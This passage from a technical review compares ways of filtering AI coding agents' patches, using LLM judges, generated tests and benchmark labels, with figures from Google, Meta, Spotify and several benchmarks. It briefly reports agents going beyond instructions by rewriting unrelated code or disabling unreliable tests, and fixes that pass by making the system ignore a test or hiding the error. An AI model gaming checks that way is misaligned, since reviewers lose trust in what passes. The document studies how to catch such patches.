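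In another case, a website had to link to a different page for one type of test run. The developers recognised these runs by a field called `ts_version`. The agent looked for `archive_file` instead, a guess based on the existing tests. The model that wrote the specification chose the same wrong field without having seen the patch. The judge accepted the patch with a score of 0.60 because it matched the specification.

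In the second case, the model calls made correlated errors. An independent specification offers little protection if its author is missing the same fact as the agent and makes the same assumption in its place. A score threshold would not have helped much in these examples either, because the wrong patches scored almost as high as the correct patch for the empty task list.

Google has continued to use this kind of judge. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) relies partly on a specification-based reviewer to select patches, and acknowledges that the reviewer may accept invalid patches or reject valid ones if the generated requirements miss relevant details. Developers can correct these requirements by hand, as in the rubric experiment by Shi and colleagues, but doing so takes some of the expert time that the filter is supposed to save.

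### Both filters together

Cambronero and colleagues then applied the judge to the bugs that passed the first filter. The last two columns below, calculated from their results, show what to expect if a reviewer reads one randomly chosen patch for each remaining bug.

| Filter | Bugs left | Success rate | Expected correct patches | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11.3% | 20 | 154 |
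| Skip unpromising bugs | 39 | 21.5% | 8 | 31 |
| Also require the judge's approval | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Also require a score in the top quarter | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Also require a score in the top tenth | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

The first row counts attempts that produced no patch as failures, so a reviewer would see fewer than 154 bad patches. The second row lists 39 bugs, but the rates reported elsewhere in the paper give 38.

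The success rate rises from 11.3% to 53%, but the two rates cover different sets of bugs. The expected number of correct patches falls from 20 to 6. Most of that loss comes from skipping bugs, not from the judge. Once the first filter has run, requiring a score in the top quarter halves the expected failures without reducing the number of correct patches, because the judge can remove wrong attempts at a bug and leave a correct one.

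The 53% is the least certain figure because it averages results from only 12 bugs. Its margin of error could be almost 30 percentage points either way. The 35% in the row above is based on twice as many bugs, with fewer correct patches lost, so it is a better guide to what a team might achieve.

The first filter helps even though the judge reads the same bug report and also sees the patch. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch may lead the judge to believe the attempt succeeded, whereas the first filter's model can only consider how clear the report is. Kaddour and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why their agents estimated success slightly better before seeing a patch than after.

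### Null pointers and sanitizer reports

The judge was more useful on 198 Java bugs that Google's agent had attempted during live use. In each bug, a program tried to use a null pointer, a reference to an object that does not exist. Code owners decided which patches were acceptable, and the researchers labelled those no owner had reviewed. A random patch that passed the build and test checks was acceptable 38% of the time. Filtering by the judge's verdict made little difference to this rate, but keeping only patches with scores in the top quarter raised it to 46%, and keeping only the top tenth raised it to 62%. The researchers do not report how many acceptable patches these cut-offs discarded.

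The researchers also tested the judge on 50 bugs found by sanitizers. These bugs have a reproduction test from the start, so the judge saw only patches that had passed it. In a manual comparison with the known fixes, a random test-passing patch was acceptable 50% of the time. Keeping only the patches with the top tenth of scores raised this to 62% with the specification and 65% without it. The specification, which had helped a lot on human-reported bugs, gave no advantage here.

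If a reviewer can read four patches per bug, filtering with the judge works worse than not filtering. Four patches chosen at random from those that passed the test include an acceptable one 74% of the time, and none of the judge's settings matched this. A reviewer who can choose among several patches gains little from a filter that also discards good ones.

The results also depend on the type of bug. The table shows each filter's lift, which is the success rate after filtering divided by the rate before any filtering.

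| Type of bug | Bugs | Reproduction test only | With judge's verdict | With top quarter | With top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data race | 17 | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.43 | 3.04 |
| Uninitialised value | 13 | 2.05 | 1.93 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| Misaligned pointer | 6 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 2.14 | 1.43 |
| Memory leak | 2 | 1.52 | 1.72 | 4.29 | 3.81 |

Adding the judge made the results worse at every setting for data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordinating. A patch can stop a race by adding a lock, which makes one thread wait for the other. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that the judge accepts such patches because they fix the reported problem, while a Google developer might reject one that makes threads wait too long. The large gains for memory leaks come from only two bugs and may be due to chance.

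A good reproduction test removes most of the obviously wrong patches. The wrong patches that remain are harder to recognise, so a judge that performs well on unfiltered patches may add little after such a test.

### Meta's judge and its confusion matrix

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Engineering Agent, which repairs code that has already entered the codebase and broken a test. A rule-based bot traces the failure to the change that probably caused it and opens a task. The agent, built on Meta's Llama models, then searches the code, edits it and runs tests, with feedback from tools that detect errors without running the program. It fixed 42.3% of 123 past failures, with one run on each.

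Each patch then goes through three checks. The broken test must pass, an LLM judge must accept the patch, and Meta's continuous integration system must build and test the affected parts of the codebase. A person reviews the patches that pass all three.

The judge is a small Llama-based model whose prompt contains ten examples each of acceptable and unacceptable patches. It gives a reason and then a verdict on whether a human engineer would accept the patch. The verdict covers more than correctness because Meta also wants to catch patches that work but rely on outdated libraries or make needless style changes. The researchers list only the patch as input, so the judge apparently does not see the failing test or the surrounding code.

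Meta's engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches to test the judge. They found 57 acceptable and 187 unacceptable. The judge discarded 72 of the unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones.

| | Judge keeps | Judge discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable** | 46 | 11 | 57 |
| **Unacceptable** | 115 | 72 | 187 |
| **Total** | 161 | 83 | 244 |

The judge accepted 46 of the 57 correct patches, a recall of 80.7%. Of the 161 patches it accepted, 46 were correct, a precision of 28.6%. That is about five points above the 23.4% of unfiltered patches that are correct. The judge also accepted 61.5% of the incorrect patches, which gives an acceptance a likelihood ratio of 1.3. This is lower than the 1.8 for Google's judge with a specification and about the same as GPT-5 mini's median in Li's experiment.

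The paper's results table appears to have its two labels swapped, which makes the judge look much better than it was. The table lists a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 38.5% for acceptable patches, but the counts in the text show that these figures are for unacceptable patches. The judge discarded 83 patches, and 72 of them were among the 187 unacceptable ones. Maddila and colleagues also describe the 86.7% as precision for low-quality patches elsewhere in the paper. A reader who relied on the table's labels would think that 87% of the patches reaching reviewers were acceptable, when the correct figure is 29%.

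Even as a measure of how well the judge rejects patches, 86.7% is only about ten points better than chance. Since 76.6% of all the patches were unacceptable, discarding patches at random would be right 76.6% of the time.

The judge removes about 6.5 unacceptable patches for each acceptable one it removes, and keeps 2.5 unacceptable patches for each acceptable one it keeps. Using it is therefore better than both keeping every patch and discarding every patch only if losing an acceptable patch is between 2.5 and 6.5 times as bad as showing a reviewer an unacceptable one. For Google's judge on the human-reported bugs, the range is about 2.4 to 10.

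Maddila and colleagues say their priority is to avoid wasting reviewers' time or losing their trust. The judge passes more than three-fifths of the unacceptable patches, so the more weight Meta gives to this priority, the harder the judge is to justify. The results may also slightly overstate the judge's performance. The researchers revised the prompt several times before settling on one with high precision for rejections, and it is unclear whether they used the same 244 patches to choose it.

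### Why the landed patches do not measure the judge

From February to April 2025, the Engineering Agent published 1,589 patches for review. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, which is 25.5% of the published patches and 31.5% of the reviewed ones. Maddila and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests and the judge catch poor patches before engineers see them.

The judge's contribution cannot be determined from the figures because every published patch had passed the judge and there was no comparison group without it. The patches had also passed the previously failing test and the continuous integration checks, and the team improved other parts of the system in response to engineers' feedback.

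The share of patches that landed does not measure precision either. Engineers never reviewed 304 of the patches. In a sample of 100 comments, 47 were mostly about tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed only intermittently, so a sound patch could go unused. Another 19 described partly correct patches as useful, and engineers sometimes built on these or landed them as improvements.

The similarity between the 25.5% and the 23.4% of acceptable patches in the judge's test does not show that the judge had little effect, because the two sets contain different patches and landing a patch is not the same as labelling it acceptable. To measure the effect, Meta could send reviewers a random sample of the patches the judge rejects, mixed with accepted ones and without the verdicts. The reviews would give both of the judge's error rates on the current agent's patches.

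Some comments describe problems that a judge could not detect from the patch alone. Eleven were about patches that made sense in isolation but did not fit the production environment. One of these would have removed a flag that a running program still used. Six other comments were mostly about whether the agent should have changed the test instead of the code. Meta responded to these six by adding a rule that fails any patch that too closely reverses the change that broke the test.

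Another Meta system, like Google's, filters before it generates patches. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes MetaMateCR, which writes patches in response to reviewers' comments. A classifier first selects comments that call for a change. Developers accepted 21.2% of the patches they saw, which corresponds to 10.5% of the comments the classifier selected. These rates do not measure how many useful comments the classifier skipped.

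### Spotify's judge, added and then removed

Spotify uses an agent called Honk to make the same change, such as a Java upgrade, across thousands of software components. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) explains that the company added a judge because some agents went beyond their instructions, for example by rewriting unrelated code or disabling unreliable tests. After a patch passes formatting, build and test checks, the judge reads the diff and the original prompt. If it objects, the agent can use its feedback to try to correct the patch.

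Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent successfully corrected its work in about half of those. Roughly one session in eight was therefore vetoed and not successfully corrected. Spotify had not evaluated the judge's accuracy, so some of the vetoed patches may have been good.

Spotify later removed the judge. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify employees, explains that the judge was too rigid and blocked valid changes. As the models improved, verification steps in the agent's prompt were enough. In an interview for Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, said the judge had been very important at first. Citing figures from memory, he said it had raised the success rate of pull requests from roughly 20–30% to 80%.

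A judge that vetoes a quarter of sessions could not have produced such a large gain by itself. Suppose 25 of 100 sessions would have succeeded without it. If it vetoed 25 sessions, all of them failures, the success rate among sessions that passed the judge would be 33%. If the agent then turned half of the vetoed sessions into successes, that rate would rise to 43%. Gustavsson was describing early versions, whose judge may have vetoed far more sessions. Spotify was also improving its models and breaking tasks into smaller parts around that time, which may account for some of the gain.

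Spotify's decision to remove the judge makes sense if the agent's patches had become much better. A judge with fixed error rates can be useful when 20% of patches are correct, but if that share rises to 78%, most of the patches it discards can be correct (see the earlier table of base rates). Spotify has not published the figures needed to check whether this happened.

Honk no longer uses the judge and now relies on builds and tests in the company's continuous integration system and on automatic checks of coding standards. Human review is still needed. According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026), developers now have 76% more pull requests to review, and the company is working out which ones it can safely merge without human review.

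### Google's FlowAgent, with rules instead of a judge

*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a newer Google system that repairs test failures in changes developers have not yet submitted. It filters patches using only tests and simple rules. It has to be quick, because half of developers edit their code within about 27 minutes of the failure. Its median time to a successful fix is just under 10 minutes.

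Rules first exclude cases such as unreliable tests and changes with more than 100 files or 1,000 lines. These rules removed 1.79 million of the 2.57 million changes with failing tests. The agent then tries to fix the rest and must finish with a passing test run. The last rules discard a fix if the developer has already modified or submitted the change. A model summarises each fix for the developer, but no model judges whether the fix is correct.

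Before the launch, three experienced developers reviewed FlowAgent's fixes for 195 failures and judged 131 (67%) correct and the other 64 wrong or not quite right. The developers did not own the code, so they may have misjudged some fixes.

Since October 2025, FlowAgent has posted fixes on 295,508 changes across the company. Developers previewed fixes on 65,069 of these and applied them on 28,554, which is 44% of the changes with a preview and 10% of those with a posted fix. As at Meta, these rates understate how often the fixes were right. Some developers typed a correct fix by hand instead of pressing the button to apply it, and others had already solved the problem when the fix arrived.

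Some of the wrong fixes made the test pass by defeating its purpose. One made the system ignore the test, and another wrapped the failing check in code that hid the error. FlowAgent also sometimes reversed the developer's change, which developers found frustrating. Ziftci and colleagues are adding a step that checks whether a fix removes tests or undoes the developer's change.

That is a much narrower question than whether a patch is correct, and it should be easier to answer without discarding good fixes. But this check would not catch a fix that goes against what the developer intended. One developer rejected a suggestion because it sorted a list that was not supposed to be sorted.

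## Filtering by running generated tests

A new bug has no hidden tests, but a model can write a test from the issue, and the filter can run it on every patch. This requires only the issue and the existing code, which a reference-free judge can also use, so it is the fairest alternative to compare a judge with.

### From an issue to a test

A model reads the issue and the relevant code, then writes one or more tests for the behaviour the issue asks for. The system runs the tests on the unpatched code, where they should fail because the bug is still there. It then applies each patch to a clean copy of the code, runs the same tests, and keeps the patches that pass.

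Failing on the unpatched code is weak evidence that a test is good, because a broken test fails too. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (*Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*, 2026) had GPT-4o write a test for each of 449 SWE-bench Verified issues, and 406 of the tests failed on the unpatched code. Of the tests that ran properly and failed because the program gave a wrong result, half passed with the developers' fix. Of the tests that crashed themselves, for example because of a syntax error, only 9% passed with the fix.

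A test can also work and still be too weak to catch an incorrect patch. For the SymPy bug, the obvious test creates the point (1, 2) with evaluation off and checks that no error appears. Both the developers' fix and CodeStory's incorrect patch pass this test. The model would also have to test a point with an imaginary coordinate to catch CodeStory's patch, but it might not write that test because the issue describes only a point with real coordinates.

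### Requiring every test to pass, or just one

If the model writes several tests, the team has to decide how many of them a patch must pass. Suppose each of three tests accepts 50% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones, and the tests err independently. The table applies different rules to 1,000 hypothetical patches, 200 of them correct.

| Rule | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches kept | Precision |
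|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Pass all three | 25 | 1 | 97% |
| Pass at least two | 100 | 22 | 82% |
| Pass at least one | 175 | 217 | 45% |

A broken test rejects every correct patch if patches must pass all the tests, and a weak test can let a wrong patch through if they need to pass only one. Real tests for the same issue are usually based on the same interpretation of it, so their errors are correlated and the rules will differ less than they do here.

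### Early filters: SWT-Bench, Otter++ and e-Otter++

In *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) had SWE-agent, an early coding agent, use GPT-4 to write both fixes and tests. They kept a fix only if it passed every generated test. Filtering raised precision from about 18% to 47.8% but kept only about ten of the roughly 50 correct fixes (20%).

Recall was low because the agent wrote working tests, ones that reproduced the bug and passed on the developers' fix, for only 16% of the issues. For seven issues it wrote both working tests and a correct fix, about as many as one would expect by chance, so being able to fix a bug did not make the agent more likely to write a good test for it.

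*Otter* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used a looser rule. Its system, Otter++, generated five tests per issue, and the filter discarded a patch only if it failed all five. On patches from 22 leading agents, precision was 65–92% and recall 30–41%, with one exception. A year later, the same group's e-Otter++ generated ten tests per issue and apparently used the same rule. Recall rose to 48–73%.

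To get more working tests, e-Otter++ gives the model several rewritten versions of the issue and different selections of code. If a test fails on the unpatched code, another model call reads the log and decides whether the failure matches the bug in the issue. If it doesn't, the model requests more code and repairs the test, up to ten times.

The table compares the three systems. A "valid" test fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. The likelihood ratios are calculated from precision and recall.

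| Tests | Issues with a valid test | Recall | Precision, before → after | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, pass all | 16% | 20% | 18% → 48% | 4.1 |
| Otter++, pass any of five (one leading agent's patches) | 44% | 33% | 61% → 92% | 7.3 |
| e-Otter++ with GPT-4o, pass any of ten (top agent's patches) | 58% | 58% | 74% → 82% | 1.5 |
| e-Otter++ with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pass any of ten (top agent's patches) | 72% | 73% | 74% → 79% | 1.3 |

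Recall rises roughly in line with the share of issues that have a valid test. The e-Otter++ filters had higher recall than the Otter++ filter in the table, but they also accepted far more wrong patches (38% and 56%, compared with about 5%). Across the five agents in the e-Otter++ experiment, the likelihood ratio was between 1.3 and 2.2, about the same as for judges that only read the patch.

Ten tests give a wrong patch ten chances to pass, which probably explains part of the change. The patches also came from stronger agents, whose mistakes may be harder to catch, as Li found with judges. The experiments differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

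Recall on new bugs may be lower than the table suggests. Ahmed and colleagues tried e-Otter++ with Claude on 267 issues from 2025, after the model's training data ended. e-Otter++ wrote at least one valid test for 59% of them, compared with 72% on SWE-bench Verified. The 2025 issues also came from less popular projects, so memorised code may not be the only reason for the drop.

### SWEPatchTest and its measures

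A test can be valid by this definition and still reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures both errors by running generated tests on many patches for each issue. Its 619 tasks, in ten programming languages, come from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, a set of long tasks that is separate from the trained scorer of the same name.

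The benchmark contains 82,579 patches written by agents using 23 models. Of these, 27,749 passed the official tests and count as correct, and the other 54,830 count as wrong. The researchers removed near-duplicates and kept at most 128 correct and 128 wrong patches per task.

Each agent under test writes a set of tests from the issue and the repository. The researchers run this set unchanged on the buggy code, on the developers' fix and on every patch. The set accepts a patch only if all of its tests pass. A run that times out or gives no stable result counts as neither an acceptance nor a rejection. There are four main measures:

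- **Gold Recognition Rate:** the share of tasks for which the tests fail on the buggy code and pass with the developers' fix.
- **Correct Patch Acceptance Rate:** the share of correct patches that the tests accept, averaged over tasks. This is recall with equal weight for every task.
- **Wrong Patch Detection Rate:** the share of wrong patches that the tests reject, also averaged over tasks. Subtracting it from 100% gives the highest possible false acceptance rate, because some of the remaining runs may be unresolved.
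- **Joint Validation Rate:** the share of tasks for which the tests recognise the developers' fix, accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one.

| Agent's model | Developers' fix recognised | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | at least 4.4 | 9.21% |
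| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | at least 3.8 | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | at least 4.7 | 7.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 74.12% | 76.47% | at least 3.0 | 5.49% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 49.60% | 84.69% | 61.68% | at least 4.0 | 5.17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.03% | 82.53% | 49.36% | at least 2.8 | 4.52% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | at least 2.1 | 5.98% |

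Most of these agents write tests that are better at rejecting wrong patches than at accepting correct ones. GPT-5.6-sol's tests catch the most wrong patches but also reject half of the correct ones. Opus 4.8's tests accept about three-quarters of the correct patches but may also accept up to a quarter of the wrong ones.

GPT-5.6-sol has the highest joint validation rate, with tests that accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one on 57 of the 619 tasks (9.21%). The rate is low partly because one misjudged patch fails the task, and the average task has 45 correct and 89 wrong patches. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected every wrong patch on 48% of tasks and accepted every correct one on 29%, but these were often different tasks.

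A filter can be useful without meeting this standard. A team with ten attempts at a bug only needs the tests to keep one correct patch and remove most of the wrong ones, so the acceptance and rejection rates matter more than the joint rate. By those measures, Opus 5's tests look like a better filter than GPT-5.6-sol's, because they accept many more correct patches and have a slightly higher likelihood ratio. GPT-5.6-sol's lead over Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in joint validation is also small enough to be due to chance.

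Results vary widely between sources. On the Multilingual tasks, tests written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted 79% of correct patches and rejected 83% of wrong ones. On DeepSWE, they accepted only 34% of correct patches but rejected 97% of wrong ones.

The benchmark leaves out easy tasks, so generated tests would probably do better on an ordinary mix of issues. The researchers started with 1,144 tasks and removed those whose official tests looked weak or tied to one implementation. They then removed tasks for which a panel of test-writing agents consistently produced valid tests.

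### A Caddy test that errs both ways

One task concerns Caddy, a web server whose `default_bind` option sets the network addresses it listens on. When a user listed several addresses, Caddy failed to read the second one and did not start. The fix had to allow several addresses while still letting individual sites override them.

GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed with the developers' fix. But it made two choices that the issue does not settle:

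- The test ignores the order of the addresses, while the official tests check it. It therefore accepted a patch that counts as wrong.
- The test expects an error when `default_bind` is empty. The official tests have no such requirement, so it rejected a patch that counts as correct.

Across all the patches for this task, the test rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones. An acceptance therefore had a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5, well below the average for GPT-5.6-sol's tests.

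The false rejection is clearly the test's fault, because the test added a requirement. The false acceptance is less clearly the test's fault, because the issue doesn't specify the order of the addresses. A developer who cared only about the reported problem might have accepted the patch.

### Why generated tests reject so many correct patches

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that generated checks are too strict. In the study, 19 models wrote programs to decide whether a solution to a task is valid. These programs can run tests, inspect the patch directly, or do both. Across 222 tasks of several kinds, the programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. On the 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they accepted 40% of valid patches on average.

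In four runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs rejected every solution, and those programs accounted for at least 93% of the false rejections. In a patch filter, this pattern would make repeated attempts at a bug less useful, because a faulty check would often reject every correct patch.

For one issue in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, two of the generated programs did not allow changes to a folder that a fix could legitimately edit, and both rejected all four valid patches. The agents had tested their programs, but only on patches that changed other folders. Yin and colleagues recommend testing a checker on solutions that vary in ways the task allows, but they did not measure how much this helps.

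Other tests contain plain bugs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports a defect rate of 61.9% among tests that models wrote to close gaps in existing test suites. Most of the tests failed even on the developers' fix. In a small sample, the causes included a wrong import path and a check for the opposite of the documented behaviour.

A judge's approval of the tests can't replace running them. In the same audit, a judge concluded that new tests had closed the gap in seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed this for only one. Across 168 pairs of tests and bad patches, the judge's verdicts agreed only moderately with the results of running the tests (kappa of 0.41).

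Training can lower both error rates at once. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of test writing, chosen for how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. It accepted 52% of correct patches and rejected 72% of wrong ones, compared with 25% and 21% for the same model trained only on repairs.

### What happens when the tests are loosened

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, tested a method for making generated tests less strict. They build benchmark tasks from developers' recorded conversations with coding agents, and few of these tasks come with usable tests. A model therefore writes the tests, which have to meet three conditions:

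- They pass with the developers' fix in three separate runs.
- They fail on the original code.
- They reject altered versions of the fix, each of which breaks one requirement.

Another agent then attempts the task without seeing the tests. The test writer reads this agent's patch and decides whether it meets the requirements. If the test results don't match this decision, the test writer revises the tests.

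The researchers compared the first and final versions of the tests on 30 tasks where this process had changed them. GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.5 each supplied 87 patches, and GPT-6 Astra judged which were correct. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

| | GPT-5.6-terra's patches, first → final tests | GPT-5.5's patches, first → final tests |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection | 68.0% → 34.0% | 80.9% → 48.9% |
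| False acceptance | 8.1% → 24.3% | 12.5% → 30.0% |
| Precision | 84% → 79% | 64% → 67% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 4.0 → 2.7 | 1.5 → 1.7 |

After the tests were revised, the false rejection rate fell by 32 to 34 percentage points and the false acceptance rate rose by 16 to 18. The final tests kept 17 more correct patches and 6 more wrong ones from GPT-5.6-terra, and 15 more correct and 7 more wrong from GPT-5.5. For a team whose reviewers read every kept patch, the final tests are better unless keeping a wrong patch is more than two or three times as bad as losing a correct one. The likelihood ratio for acceptance rose for one model and fell for the other, so the revision did not consistently make acceptance stronger evidence that a patch is correct.

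The full method needs the developers' fix, so a team could not use it on a new bug. The team could still use an agent's patches to look for tests that are too strict, but a model would have to decide whether the patch or the test was wrong. The labels here also came from a model, and the sample includes only tasks where the tests had changed.

### Generated tests compared with judges

The next table applies the published error rates to 1,000 patches, 200 of them correct. It counts unresolved test runs as rejections. The judges' figures are their median rates in Li's experiment.

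| Filter | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches kept | Precision | Likelihood ratio: acceptance | Likelihood ratio: rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5's tests | 134 | up to 113 | at least 54% | at least 4.7 | at most 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol's tests | 100 | up to 91 | at least 52% | at least 4.4 | at most 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8's tests | 153 | up to 207 | at least 42% | at least 3.0 | at most 0.32 |
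| GPT-6 Sol reading the patch | 156 | 320 | 33% | 1.9 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash reading the patch | 181 | 526 | 26% | 1.4 | 0.28 |

Passing generated tests is stronger evidence that a patch is correct than a judge's approval, for which the likelihood ratio is usually between 1.3 and 2. Opus 4.8's tests keep almost the same number of correct patches as the judge GPT-6 Sol, but at least 113 fewer wrong ones. Failing generated tests is not stronger evidence than a judge's rejection. Failing GPT-5.6-sol's tests may be weaker evidence than rejection by either judge, because those tests reject so many correct patches.

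However, the size of the gap is uncertain because the judges and the tests were evaluated on different tasks and patches. The judges assessed Python patches for SWE-bench Verified, while the tests covered harder tasks in ten languages. The patches in SWEPatchTest also came from a different mix of agents, including some older models whose mistakes may be easier to catch. On SWE-bench Verified, the e-Otter++ filters had likelihood ratios of only 1.3 to 2.2, although older models wrote their tests and the passing rule was looser.

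Existing comparisons on the same patches measure selection rather than filtering. The rubric experiment in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* also included tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table compares these tests with GPT-5 scoring each patch directly, when each method is used to choose one of 16 attempts per issue.

| Method | Qwen3-32B's attempts resolved | Qwen3-Coder-30B's attempts resolved |
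|---|---|---|
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge scoring the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |

The judge did slightly better in both cases. DeepSWE's generated tests did slightly better than its trained scorer on another agent's attempts, described earlier. Ties between patches also hurt tests in selection, but a filter does not need to break ties.

A direct comparison would run the tests and the judge on the same patches, then report both error rates for each and how often both accept the same wrong patch. If their errors were independent, requiring approval from both GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5's tests would keep about 104 correct patches and at most 45 wrong ones out of the 1,000, for a precision of about 70%. The real precision is probably lower, since both can miss the same subtle mistake.

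### Environments, flaky tests and model calls

Writing tests costs more than asking a judge, but the amounts are small. Otter++ cost about $0.09 per issue, and e-Otter++ cost $1.10 to $2.75, depending on the model and on whether the total includes generating the patches used to choose among tests. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tests cost about $0.50 per issue to write and a tenth of a cent per patch to run, while grading a patch against a rubric cost about a third of a cent. If judging a patch directly costs about as much as grading it against a rubric, a judge is cheaper for fewer than roughly 250 patches per issue.

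Reviewers' time is likely to matter more to a company. If the 1,000 patches in the comparison above were ten attempts at each of 100 issues, writing tests at $0.50 per issue would cost $50. If the error rates were the same for those patches, reviewers would have at least 113 fewer wrong patches to review with Opus 4.8's tests than with GPT-6 Sol's verdicts.

Running the code is the bigger obstacle. Ahmed and colleagues report that setting up the environment took 5 to 10 minutes per issue, even for projects that already had benchmark environments. The number of runs also grows quickly. The Otter++ experiment needed 49,390 container runs to test patches from 22 agents with five tests per issue.

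Some tests are flaky, meaning they pass on one run and fail on another although the code has not changed. Even tests written by developers can be flaky. Mündler and colleagues excluded 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks because the developers' own fix did not pass reliably or could not run without errors. The main causes were flaky tests, faulty set-ups and time-outs. In Django's flaky tests, for example, some web requests occasionally returned a server error.

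A filter that treats every failed run as a rejection will lose correct patches for such reasons. Lu, Wang and colleagues therefore rerun tests that give inconsistent results and reject a patch only if it fails consistently. A team using this approach still has to decide what to do with unresolved patches. It could send them to a judge, which doesn't need a working environment.

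## How far the tests and reviewers used for scoring can be trusted

Most of the error rates given so far come from comparing a judge's verdicts with the results of a project's hidden tests. If the tests misclassify a patch, the judge's score is wrong too, which can make the judge look worse than it is, and in some cases better.

### How a wrong label changes a judge's score

Weak tests let wrong patches pass. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, give an example from seaborn, a Python plotting library. The patch was meant to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The official test only covers the case where both inputs have missing values. An IBM agent's patch drops the missing values from each input separately, then raises an error if the two inputs no longer have the same length. It passes the official test but crashes when only x has a missing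 value. A judge's correct rejection of this patch would therefore count as a false rejection, as with CodeStory's SymPy patch.

Overly strict tests fail correct patches. OpenAI describes a task about `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The developers' pull request fixed three issues with the function, and the tests check all three. The agent is given only one, that the function misses the root 0. Agents often fix this issue correctly but fail the tests for the other two. A judge that accepted such a patch would be right, but its verdict would count as a false acceptance.

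The following invented example shows the effect on precision and recall. A judge receives 1,000 patches, 600 correct and 400 wrong. It accepts 90% of the correct patches and 30% of the wrong ones. The weak tests pass 150 of the wrong patches, and the over-strict tests fail 100 of the correct ones. The last column again uses the weak tests, but the judge accepts 60% of the 150 wrong patches that pass them and 12% of the other 250.

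| | True value | Measured with weak tests | Measured with over-strict tests | Measured with weak tests that miss the same mistakes as the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 78% | 90% | 84% |
| False acceptance | 30% | 30% | 42% | 12% |
| Precision | 82% | 89% | 68% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 7.0 |

Weak tests lower measured recall because some of the judge's correct rejections count as mistakes. They also raise measured precision because some wrong patches that the judge keeps count as correct. Over-strict tests raise the measured false acceptance rate and lower measured precision.

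The second and third columns assume that the judge treats mislabelled patches like any others. Let *w* be the share of passing patches that are wrong and *v* the share of failing patches that are correct. The measured recall *T*′ and false acceptance rate *F*′ are then

*T*′ = (1 − *w*)*T* + *wF* and *F*′ = (1 − *v*)*F* + *vT*.

Subtracting *F*′ from *T*′ gives *T*′ − *F*′ = (1 − *w* − *v*)(*T* − *F*). Label errors of this kind therefore always make a judge look worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones.

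The last column shows why that assumption matters. A wrong patch that passes the tests usually has no obvious fault, so a judge may miss it too. Many of the judge's false acceptances are then scored as correct, which makes the judge look much more accurate than it is.

### Wrong patches that pass

Wang and colleagues examined 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's own tests, not just the test files that the benchmark uses, and found that 7.8% of the patches had broken something.

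The researchers then used their tool PatchDiff, which uses GPT-4o mini to generate tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. It found a difference in behaviour between the agent's patch and the developers' fix for 29.6% of the patches. A difference does not prove that the patch is wrong, so they reviewed 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issues did not specify the behaviour in question.

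One undecided patch was for Matplotlib, where saving a figure with Python's pickle module caused an error. The agent's patch removes the figure's link to its drawing area, and the link is still missing when the figure is loaded again. The developers' fix keeps the drawing area accessible. The issue report does not specify which behaviour is right.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, counting only those that are certainly wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%.

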